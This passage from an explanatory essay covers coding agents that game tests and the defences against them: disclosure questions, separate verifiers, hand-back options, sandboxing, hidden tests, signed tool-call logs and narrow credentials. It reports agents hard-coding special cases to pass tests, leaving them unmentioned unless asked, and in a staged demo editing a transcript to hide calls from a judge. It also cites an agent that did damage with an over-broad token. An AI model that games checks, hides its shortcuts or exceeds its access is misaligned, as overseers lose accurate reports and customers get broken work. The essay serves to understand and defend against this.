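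Asking for disclosure also helped. At the end of each run, Ghosh asked the agent to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. Agents admitted the special case in all 55 reports on gamed tasks. Without the question, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 runs. A completion gate could include the same question, which would require only one more reply. It should work best when the agent knows it took a shortcut, and less well when the agent believes its own faulty check, as Kimi K3 may have done with the game console.

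Only a small part of the cheating seems to come from agents that try honestly, are repeatedly refused, and then cheat. In one of the tests by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and honest success from 80% to 83%. Ghosh found that 16 of the 55 special cases were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test.

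A second agent can review the work, as long as it doesn't see the test result first. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), separate verifiers blocked most gamed solutions, but most verifiers accepted more of them when shown that the solution had passed its tests. When coding agents reviewed their own work, every agent tested gamed less, though most still produced some gamed solutions.

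An agent can also respond to a strict gate by handing the task back. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks. If 20 of 1,000 tasks are impossible and the agent wrongly hands back 3% of the others, then at GPT-5's rates the option prevents 9 gamed results and creates about 29 needless questions. That is worthwhile if each question takes a few minutes and a gamed result reaches customers.

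If the 3% were 30%, people would face nearly 300 needless questions and would soon tell the agent to stop asking. The opposite failure is an agent that endlessly reruns a test that cannot pass. A limit on attempts or spending can safely end such a run, as long as the harness records it as unfinished.

### Friction built into the environment

An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and a confirmation prompt works only if the user leaves it switched on and reads it. Friction is harder to avoid when it comes from limits on what the agent's account can access. An agent without the password for the live database can't migrate the live table, however it phrases the command. Nor can an agent weaken a test that the harness keeps on a machine the agent can't access.

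*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, shows how much work it takes to stop agents from scoring without doing the task. It runs the agent's code under an account that can neither read the expected answers nor write the score, and it shuts down the agent's processes before grading. If the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the score is zero. Since some official tests are public, the benchmark also uses altered versions that the agent has never seen. During development, these checks were tested against submissions designed to cheat them.

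Records need similar protection. Ghosh's harness signs every tool call outside the agent's sandbox. In a staged demonstration, one edit to the transcript stored on the agent's side hid two calls from a simple judge that read it, but the signed record still showed them. This protection is precautionary, since Sonnet never tampered with its transcript in 40 trial runs. Signing the record was also not enough to detect all the gaming. Fixed rules applied to the signed record caught 27 of the 55 gamed solutions, while a model acting as judge caught all of them.

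Companies have to set up and maintain these protections. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer learn from failed tests. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from writing special cases to pass them. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide the rest.

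For the billing task, an engineer might need two days to create a password that works only for the rehearsal copy, set up a release system that runs approved migrations, and store the final tests where the agent can't access them. At $60 an hour, that costs $960, as much as 96 prompts that each waste ten minutes. A team whose agents work on the billing system every day could recover that within weeks, though it would also have to maintain the setup. For a single migration, the database administrator should just run the script.

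People can still undo these protections. An engineer whose agent keeps failing for lack of access can give it a password that allows more. The agent at PocketOS did its damage with a token that gave it far more access than its task required. A company could let only a separate platform team issue such passwords, but engineers would then have to wait. If a request takes three days, staff will start sharing the passwords they already have.
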